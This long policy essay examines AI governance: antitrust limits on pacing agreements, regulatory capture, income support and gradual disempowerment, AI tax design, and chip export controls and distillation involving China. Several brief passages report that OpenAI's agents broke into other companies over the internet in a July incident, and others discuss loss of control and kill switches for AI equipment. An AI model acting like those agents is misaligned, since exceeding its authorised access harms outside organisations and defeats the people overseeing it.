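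Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite as evidence the "Pacing the Frontier" statement from July, in which employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

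The plaintiffs object to private agreements, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the public replies amounted to an agreement, which may be hard because rivals may lawfully reach the same decision independently. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of safety talks. Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

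An antitrust exemption for AI companies has had little support in Washington, although some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and suggests how companies could structure safety talks in the meantime.

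The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about this in November. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. Several thought courts could use the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to competition. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

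Another expert doubted that the rule of reason could justify a slowdown at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court rejected safety as a defence for suppressing competition. If the same reasoning applies to AI, companies could not defend an agreement to slow down by showing that it prevented a catastrophe.

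Laboratories can do much safety work without agreeing on how fast anyone should go. For example, they can tell one another about a new kind of attack, test each other's models or write common standards. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already allows more of this cooperation than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC are also updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which date from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

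In comments on the new guidelines, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours (conduct the agencies promise not to challenge) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) wanted the safe harbours to cover model evaluations and information about misuse. It also wanted the agencies to remain highly suspicious of companies that share plans for future prices, output or innovation.

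An agreement between companies to pace AI development is suspect under antitrust law, because they can't agree on how fast to go without discussing their plans for innovation. A law is the simplest solution. If Congress orders every frontier company to wait 60 days, they can comply without making an agreement with each other, and elected officials decide how long the wait should be. Amodei's November outline for legislation would solve most of the antitrust problem this way, at least inside the United States.

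### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. In the argument about AI, critics often use the term to mean that established companies ask for rules because the rules keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

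One reply is that a rule can be profitable for Anthropic and still be right. Opponents also have interests. For example, a16z invests in start-ups, which would gain from weaker rules for small developers and from strict limits on what large ones may discuss. It makes more sense to judge each rule by whom it would hold back. Mandatory tests for models above a high threshold would mostly apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors, and the government could use the tests to block Anthropic's models. The charge of self-interest is stronger against a broad antitrust exemption, which would directly benefit the leading companies and place no burden on them.

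Whether a safety rule concentrates wealth and power can depend on its details. If a new testing rule covers only future models, companies that have already released untested models can go on selling them, while a newcomer has to pass the tests before it earns anything. Applying the rule to models already on sale would remove this advantage. A pacing rule can even help competitors catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and has to wait three months before using a new model for research. If the wait applies only to models more capable than any already in use, the followers don't have to wait, and the lead shrinks towards three months. If every company has to wait each time it improves its models, the leader keeps its lead.

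### Designs that reduce the conflict

Several other designs would weaken the link between safety and concentration. The government could assign outside auditors and pay them from a levy, so that companies could neither choose them nor threaten to drop them. An audit for secret loyalties would need access to a model's training data and code, as well as the finished model. Forethought also wants several independent groups to test the same systems, which would avoid concentrating power in one small organisation that approved every frontier model.

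Access duties would require the leading AI company to share its models. Forethought suggests making it offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) as its best model. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold in a year, buyers would be no more than about a year behind. If recursive self-improvement cut the time for tenfold growth to four months, buyers would be four months behind, but the gap in capability would be as large as before. The duty to sell weights would also weaken security, since someone could steal them from any company that bought them.

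Limits on profits address wealth more directly. A government could let an AI company that had invested $200 billion keep a 10% return, or $20 billion a year, with any profit above that used to lower prices or pay the public. Governments have long regulated electricity companies this way, and economists have long complained that it encourages the companies to build too much, because each extra dollar of investment raises the profit they may keep. The same rule would encourage an AI company to buy more chips and build more data centres, which would work against a government's efforts to slow AI. A tax on high profits would avoid this particular problem.

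A company with modest profits can still have dangerous power, and so can a government. Forethought therefore wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Many of these safeguards depend on the people they restrain, and a determined leader could remove some of them. Forethought expects the safeguards to be harder to remove once they are established and built into the systems, and says they must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

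## Whether income support can replace the bargaining power of work

Income support can replace lost wages, but it may not replace the bargaining power people have because employers and governments need their work. Employers lose money when staff quit or strike. Governments depend largely on taxes on people's earnings, and they need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Both therefore have a practical reason to keep people reasonably content.

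Suppose an employee's work is worth $60,000 a year to her firm. If she would accept $20,000 rather than lose the job, and she and the firm agree on the midpoint, she earns $40,000. A basic income, which the government pays to everyone whether or not they work, might let her refuse anything below $30,000, and the midpoint would then be $45,000. So cash strengthens workers' bargaining position as long as employers need them. But once an AI system can do her job for $5,000, no firm will pay her more than that. She still has the basic income, but threatening to refuse work no longer gives her any bargaining power.

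### How people could lose influence while being paid

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today, partly because of deliberate actions such as voting and choosing what to buy. They think the larger reason is that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms mostly make what people want.

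AI could remove that dependence without anyone intending it. Firms and governments that keep people in charge would fall behind rivals that don't. AI systems would also be more effective than human staff at pursuing whatever institutions already reward, including things that harm people. Companies that profit from this could spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would spread the problem from the economy to the state. People could eventually lose their command of resources and their influence over decisions, even if no AI system disobeyed an order.

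Kulveit and his co-authors describe three ties between governments and citizens that AI could weaken. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a revolt. Judges and officials can apply a bad law leniently. AI could instead bring in the revenue, do much of the policing, and draft and interpret the laws.

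Redistribution doesn't repair these ties, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could make matters worse. If most people lived on state support, "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". People would depend more on their government while it depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People could receive a generous basic income and still be relatively disempowered, so this form of disempowerment would not show up in household income statistics.

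*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the motives of people who already hold power. It describes a future in which companies replace workers with AI, so their profits stop depending on staff and governments tax the companies instead of wages. Schools, roads and hospitals no longer pay for themselves by making citizens more productive, so governments spend less on them. People without earnings or savings then have little to bargain with when they ask for help. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* applies the argument to basic income and calls work "most people's primary bargaining chip". Amodei's worry that democracy depends on people's economic leverage is a version of the same argument.

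Some history supports the idea that people gain influence when elites need them. Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* describes how elites reluctantly gave more people the vote because they needed the public for economic growth and war and wanted to prevent unrest. But plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's labour and gave them no say. Work is one source of influence among several, and it seems to help people only if they can also refuse to work, organise or leave.

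The gradual story also assumes that AI keeps improving while people become less relevant. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption throughout the literature on gradual disempowerment. A wave of job losses might cause a financial crash or a political revolt that stopped investment in AI long before people became irrelevant. The job losses might also frighten a government into automating its police sooner.

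### What oil states show

No country depends on AI revenue yet, so the best available evidence comes from countries that depend on oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low and buy loyalty, so fewer people demand a say; it pays for larger security forces; and it makes a country richer without creating the education and skilled jobs that usually help people organise.

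Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mistake cause for effect. A badly governed country may fail to build other industries, so oil makes up most of what little it exports. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. In general the countries did not, and some results suggested that they became slightly more democratic.

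Ross and Jørgen Andersen re-examined that work in 2014 and found that oil had made autocracies less likely to become democracies only since about 1980. Foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. If Ross and Andersen are right, the harm comes from a government's control of the money, so the effect of AI revenue may depend a great deal on who collects it.

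There is good evidence that oil money helps autocrats survive, but much weaker evidence that it ruins established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it still is. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that followed oil discoveries elsewhere.

They also cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries have had long-lasting autocratic rulers and resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. This fits the argument about bargaining power fairly well, because even the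 generous government was responding to a threat, and automated police and surveillance could make rulers less afraid of revolt.

Oil states still need people to staff the army and the ministries, and they know the oil will run out, which gives them some reason to develop other industries. A government with very capable AI might need few staff and would not expect its revenue to run out. But the countries most likely to receive large AI revenues include several old democracies, whose public finances are still very different from an oil state's. In the US, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate taxes only about a tenth. If corporate taxes began to replace income and payroll taxes as the main source of revenue, that would be an early warning that this difference was shrinking.

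### Votes, law and ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They see no inherent reason why such payments couldn't continue indefinitely. Taxpayers hold one another to the arrangement, since each helps fund a legal system that would punish any of them for cheating.

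Pensioners are an encouraging but unusual example. Most worked for decades and believe they earned their pensions. They have working children, and younger voters expect to grow old. They make up less than a fifth of the US population, so a large working majority supports them. If most people lived on transfers, they would hold most of the votes but would depend on a small group of owners, or a few companies, to keep paying. The destitute are a closer comparison, and governments have treated them much less generously.

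Alaska's voters have preserved a payment like this, but they couldn't stop politicians from reducing it when money ran short. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But when oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's highest court ruled that he could. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would have provided.

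Courts and constitutions can make a payment harder to cut, as long as officials obey them. People who think income support can last rely on these protections, but Kulveit and his co-authors doubt they will hold once AI enforces the law. Neither side can point to a fully automated state as evidence. A cautious government could still write the protections early, because voters who wait until AI has displaced many workers would negotiate after losing much of their leverage. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 crisis games that the research organisation RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers much too quickly for existing safety nets.

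### Comparing remedies on income and influence

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces their income. The policies that are best at providing income are often poor at providing influence, and vice versa.

| Remedy | Effect on income | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | Helps the poorest most for each dollar spent | People have only their votes, and officials check what they earn |
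| Universal basic income | Reaches everyone, at a high cost | People have only their votes, but everyone has a stake in defending the payment |
| Shares in a public fund | Small at first, and grows with the fund | The government votes the shares |
| Personally owned shares | Dividends, which may vary a lot | People vote their own shares and can own foreign companies |
| Personally owned computing | Probably small | People can withhold it, and can use AI without anyone's permission |
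| Job guarantee | A wage for those able to work | Strengthens workers while private employers still need them |

Suppose a negative income tax pays $15,000, less 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 gets $10,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $30,000. If nobody earned anything, everyone would get $15,000, as they would under a basic income of that amount. The choice between the two therefore matters mostly while many people still work.

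A basic income of $15,000 for 270 million American adults would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 14% of GDP, before any extra taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that such a payment could reduce productivity and the supply of labour, though some form of it may become necessary if AI does nearly all the work. The paper recommends tying the payment to something that grows, such as output or total capital. If the payment stayed fixed while the economy grew by 10% a year, recipients could still buy as much after ten years, but the total paid to them would have fallen from 14% of GDP to about 5%.

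Giving people the capital itself should be harder to reverse, because a government that wanted it back would have to seize property. But people can sell what they own. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's largest industries. Trammell and Ho therefore mention limits on selling shares and on borrowing against future payments. They also give a reason for handing out shares rather than cash, which is that people investing the cash themselves would probably buy too few shares. Widespread ownership protects everybody from domination by a few owners, but each buyer considers only their own benefit.

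A shareholder with one vote in 300 million has little influence over a company unless millions of others vote the same way. A public fund could cast all those votes together, but people would then depend on whoever runs the fund.

Computing hardware is a more tangible asset. The TIME article proposes that ordinary people should be able to train AI on their own data and run it on affordable machines, so that they own what replaces their labour. If US AI data centres were worth $2 trillion, an equal share would be about $5,900 per American, and a 10% return would pay $590 a year. That won't replace a salary, but owning the machines would give people AI that no company could switch off. However, wide access also makes misuse harder to stop.

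In Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal, each citizen would own equipment with a "kill switch" that lets them redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then strike by withholding machines, as workers withhold labour. The switches might also help with loss of control, since millions of people could each turn off part of a runaway system. But Trammell and Ho say a badly designed version would be immensely risky, and a hacker or an AI system that seized the switches could shut down the country.

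A job guarantee tries to keep the bargaining power of work instead of replacing it, and there is good evidence from India that it can. The Indian government promised rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Andhra Pradesh later made these payments more reliable, starting in randomly chosen areas, and Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the effects. Poor households' earnings rose by about 14%, and about 86% of that gain came from outside the programme, largely because private employers paid more. Workers could turn down bad offers because they could take work in the programme instead.

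A guaranteed public job pushed up private wages because farmers and builders needed the workers who could take it. If AI and robots could do the private jobs more cheaply, the guarantee would no longer have this effect. A public job would still give workers some bargaining power if other people relied on the work, as they do on care for the elderly, because a strike would then hurt. Workers would not have that power in a job the government had invented to keep them busy.

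### Google DeepMind's evaluations

In July, the DeepMind Institute, part of the AI company Google DeepMind, published *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), which compares eleven policies under four headings: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Scoring agency separately from welfare is useful because a combined score could hide that a policy pays people well but gives them no power.

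A companion paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses several AI agents to automatically evaluate 24 measures affecting work, welfare and taxes. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It proposes a "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy, which governments would introduce in phases.

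In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a choice delivers and what the best choice would have delivered in the same circumstances. A cautious government picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The scores below are invented and show how well off each policy leaves people, out of ten.

| Policy | Mild disruption | Heavy job loss | No work left | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
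| Retraining | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Shares in a public fund | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The negative income tax wins here because it never does very badly, even though it comes first in only one column. If the scores measured influence instead, and retraining scored 8, 3 and 0, the tax 7, 4 and 1, and the fund 5 in every column, their largest regrets would be 5, 4 and 3 respectively, and the fund would win. Such a recommendation depends on what the scores measure and how the evaluators combine them.

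AI agents make it easy to compare many policies in many scenarios, and to repeat the comparison with different assumptions. But agents that learned from the same economics papers are likely to miss the same things, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Their judgements about welfare can draw on decades of research into taxes and benefits, but they have no data on an economy without work, so their judgements about political influence in one are closer to guesses. Researchers could test the method on past reforms whose results are known, provided the agents had not been exposed to those results. Google would also pay many of the taxes under discussion, which is another reason for outsiders to repeat the exercise.

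### What cash trials can show

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in a 2024 working paper that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income was about $1,500 lower, so $12,000 a year in cash left them roughly $10,500 ahead.

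Those effects are modest, and they count against the fear that people with a basic income would stop working. The trial is much weaker evidence about a world where work is scarce. Employers still wanted to hire people, and recipients had good reason to keep a job because they knew the money would end after three years. With 1,000 recipients spread over two states, the payments could hardly affect wages or rents. Taxpayers didn't fund the payments, so the trial couldn't test what happens when a government must raise the money every year.

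The trial also couldn't test whether recipients as a group lose influence over a government that pays them, because a trial can vary what a person receives but not whether a country's government needs its citizens. The researchers found little change in participants' political attitudes or participation, but the payments came from a nonprofit that had no power to abuse.

Better trials would still be useful. Paying everyone in some randomly chosen towns, as the Indian researchers did with whole sub-districts, would show how a basic income affects local wages and prices. According to Amodei, Anthropic has committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of promising policies.

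### When the government lives on AI

The way a government funds income support can change what it is willing to do about AI safety. Amodei suggested in June that a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He also wrote that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity" (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). If the payments rely on fast growth in AI, slowing AI puts them at risk.

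As wages shrink, governments could at first rely more on taxing consumption, which would tax the profits from AI when owners spend them. This works less well if AI companies keep putting most of their income into more chips and data centres, because a growing part of the economy is then not sold to consumers. Governments would then have to tax capital or own some of it. In a July paper on AI and the federal budget, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examine four economic scenarios and conclude that policies that work in different scenarios would be especially valuable.

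Taxes also differ in how they affect the pace of AI, and in what a government loses by interfering with it.

| What the government taxes | Effect on pace | Revenue during a pause in training | Revenue if it withdraws a popular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' profits | Little, if they can deduct training costs | Rises at first | Falls |
| Computing used for training | Slows training | Mostly disappears | Hardly changes |
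| Use of AI | Slows adoption | Holds up | Falls |
| Replacing workers | Slows adoption | Holds up | Falls if firms rehire people |
| Companies' market value | Little | Falls at once | Falls |
| Consumption in general | Little | Holds up | Falls slightly |

One advantage of profit taxes is that they give the treasury no immediate reason to object to a pause in AI training. Suppose an AI company takes in $100 billion a year, spends $40 billion on running its models and $50 billion on training new ones, and pays 25% tax on the remaining $10 billion. The government gets $2.5 billion. If it orders a one-year pause in training, taxable profit rises to $60 billion and the tax to $15 billion, though revenue in later years would be lower than without the pause.

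Letting the company deduct training costs immediately also means that the tax hardly discourages investment. If the company spends $100 and gets back $110, it earns 10%. With a 25% tax and an immediate deduction, it effectively spends $75 and gets back $82.50, which is still a 10% return. A profit tax of this kind raises money without slowing AI, which suits a government with separate safety rules but not one that hoped the tax would also slow AI.

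A tax on training slows AI directly, but the treasury and the safety agency would want different rates. Suppose developers would do 100 units of training without a tax, and each dollar of tax per unit reduces that by one unit. Revenue is highest at a tax of $50, when training falls by half and the government collects $2,500. A safety agency that wanted to cut training by 80% would need a tax of $80, which raises only $1,600. A government that depended on the money would be tempted to stop at $50.

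*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI use, which companies would pay at the point of sale. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and AI companies often charge by the token.) A country could collect this tax from its own customers even if the model ran abroad, so developers would have less to gain by moving. The tax would also keep raising revenue during a pause in training. But the government would lose money each time a faulty model was withdrawn, and after an incident like OpenAI's in July, withdrawing a model quickly may be the most important thing a government can do.

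Owning shares creates the sharpest conflict, because share prices depend on expected growth. If a pause cut the value of AI companies by a third, a public fund that owned $7 trillion of them would lose more than $2 trillion on paper, probably on the day of the announcement. Citizens who held the shares directly would see the loss in their own accounts and might therefore oppose the pause.

### Ways to limit the conflict

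A government can avoid depending on each year's revenue by saving it in a fund, as Norway does with its oil income. Norway's fund invests only abroad, and the government aims to spend about 3% of its value each year. Suppose a country had built up a similar fund of $5 trillion and was adding $500 billion a year from AI taxes. If a slowdown halved those taxes for a year, the fund would be $250 billion smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the government would have about $7.5 billion less to spend each year. A country that spent its AI taxes as they came in would have to cover the whole $250 billion shortfall that year.

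Norway could save its oil money because ordinary taxes still paid for most of its government. If AI taxes have to replace lost taxes on wages, little will be left to save. A country would therefore have to start building a fund while most people still had jobs, but AI revenue would be much smaller then. Even a fund that invested outside the AI industry would depend on AI if AI drove growth throughout the economy.

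Governments can also separate revenue collection from safety regulation. The US Minerals Management Service used to collect royalties from offshore oil and regulate the safety of the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the government gave these jobs to different agencies. An AI safety agency could likewise have a fixed budget and no part in collecting AI taxes. This would protect officials from pressure inside their own agency, but not from a president who needs the revenue.

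The households that receive the payments need protection too. If a basic income rises and falls with AI profits, a pause cuts everyone's cheque, and people with no other income have the most reason to vote against the pause. Tying the payment to average output over several years would make the cut smaller, and a reserve could prevent it for a while. If AI taxes paid for $1 trillion of basic income a year and a pause reduced that revenue by 30%, a reserve of $300 billion would keep the cheques unchanged for a year.

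## Export controls, competition with China and global inequality

Rivalry between states makes it harder to act on any of the three risks. A limit on AI training may let a rival catch up, and a heavy tax may send data centres abroad. A rule that keeps people in their jobs may leave employers less productive than their foreign competitors. Even a country that could keep funding its basic income during a pause in AI training might still refuse to pause, because other countries might carry on.

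### Why a country might not want to slow down alone

A government has the most influence over AI that companies develop on its own territory. It can inspect the laboratory, delay a release or make a company wait before using a new model for research. Suppose a country hosts 40% of the world's frontier training and taxes it so heavily that half of that training moves abroad. Its safety rules would then cover only 20% of frontier training, and the danger to the world would have hardly changed.

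Amodei argued in January that a lead in AI could also become very hard to reverse once each generation helps to build the next. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party gaining such a lead, because China combines strength in AI with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance.

A country can adopt some measures without losing its position. A surcharge on AI use, for example, gives developers little reason to leave. A large market also gives a government influence over foreign companies. The European Union has few frontier companies, but its AI Act applies to American developers that sell there. Product rules are much less effective against harm that a system causes before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

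Critics of racing reply that it makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies over the internet, and a more capable group of agents could do so across borders just as easily. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, teams take fewer precautions the more they dislike a rival winning. Knowing more about one another's progress can reduce precautions further, because teams in a close race have more to gain by skipping them.

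How much a government values winning makes a large difference here. In the invented example below, two countries each choose whether to race or pace themselves. Each percentage point of risk that people lose control of AI counts as one point of harm to both countries. Falling behind adds 15 points to a country's harm, and winning subtracts 10.

| What the two countries do | Chance of losing control | Harm to a country that paces | Harm to a country that races |
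|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4% | 4 | – |
| One races | 12% | 12 + 15 = 27 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Both race | 20% | – | 20 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 20 points of harm when they could have had 4. But suppose both governments decide that winning is worth only 5 points, perhaps because they doubt that the winner could control what it had built. Racing against a country that paces itself then leads to 7 points of harm, which is worse than the 4 from pacing together. Neither country would want to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep. Each would still race if it expected the other to, so both would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

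### Amodei's plan to buy time with chip controls

In his January essay, Amodei proposes that the United States and its allies refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which wouldn't require China's agreement. He thinks this would slow China down for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. Democracies could use this "buffer" to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. In September he still held that America could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

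In principle, chip controls could give the United States more time to pause AI development before China caught up. If China were six months of normal progress behind and the United States stopped, China would catch up in six months at normal speed, or in a year if chip controls halved its speed.

The controls have to keep the chips out of China, though. Amodei wrote in January that they "appear to mostly just work", but CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) later mentioned reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

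Chinese companies can also rent chips over the internet from data centres elsewhere. A rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it is too early to know how well it works.

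For export controls to work, fewer chips must also lead to less capable AI. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models. By that measure, the lead is much shorter than the extra year or two of caution that Amodei hoped in September it would allow.

The true lead may be larger, both because of unreleased models and because chips determine how many copies of a model a developer can run as well as how good it is. A company with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many agents on AI research, even if each agent is just as capable. Chip controls could therefore matter more as AI does more of the research.

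### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A November Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), gives an example from a 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times.

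In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an enormous scale. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies believe distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly shortens the time they need to develop a model.

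Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later, and DeepSeek had published the first versions of both its models by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, in which case this part of the advisory explains little about how DeepSeek first caught up.

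An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice, the state-run *Global Times* reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

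This disagreement matters for pacing as well as for chip controls. If Washington is right, controls on chips alone achieve less than Amodei hoped, because Chinese companies can get some of the benefit of American chips through American models. But a company that relies on copying has trouble getting past the model it copies. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If the United States slowed down, a company that relied on copying might catch up and then slow down too. An American slowdown is riskier if Chinese progress comes mostly from Chinese engineering.

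Distillation can't replace chips entirely, since it doesn't reproduce everything a leading model can do and the new model still needs computing power. The agencies suggest that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Altered answers could mislead legitimate customers whom a company wrongly suspects. Keeping a model private would prevent outsiders from distilling it, but would also keep the public from using it.

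### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

American companies could use the time gained from a lead over China to race one another rather than to be more careful, which is why Amodei's January plan also includes a common legal framework for companies in democracies. By December the administration had tightened the chip rules but had only a voluntary accord on safety. Politicians can also try to protect the lead rather than use it to slow down, as Johnson did when he opposed a moratorium.

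Chip controls may make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei's plan for global coordination would eventually need. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. But the controls also let the United States offer to sell China more chips in return for limits on training that inspectors could verify. If China later broke the agreement, however, it would keep the chips, and the United States would have lost part of its buffer.

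### What this costs poorer countries

Most computing capacity for AI is in a few countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their worldwide dataset and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the dataset covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal since it ended in March 2025. Oxford researchers, whose figures *The New York Times* published in June 2025, counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

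A country can use AI, and lose jobs to it, without having its own data centre. Suppose an American bank pays a firm in Manila $15,000 a year for each call-centre worker, then switches to an AI service that costs $3,000 a year per worker replaced. For each of those workers, the Philippines loses $15,000 of annual income. The bank's profit rises by $12,000, on which the United States can collect $2,520 at its 21% federal rate, and it may also be able to tax the AI company. The Philippine government has less revenue and another unemployed worker to support. Outsourcing employs about 1.8 million people in the Philippines, so this could become a large problem.

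The American proposals for redistribution, such as OpenAI's public wealth fund and Sanders' sovereign wealth fund, would pay Americans and not people in other countries. Amodei worries about "geographic inequality", in which Silicon Valley becomes an economy of its own and leaves the rest of the world behind. Francesco Fuso Nerini of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute warns that a small number of companies and countries may capture most of the trillions of dollars a year that generative AI could create.

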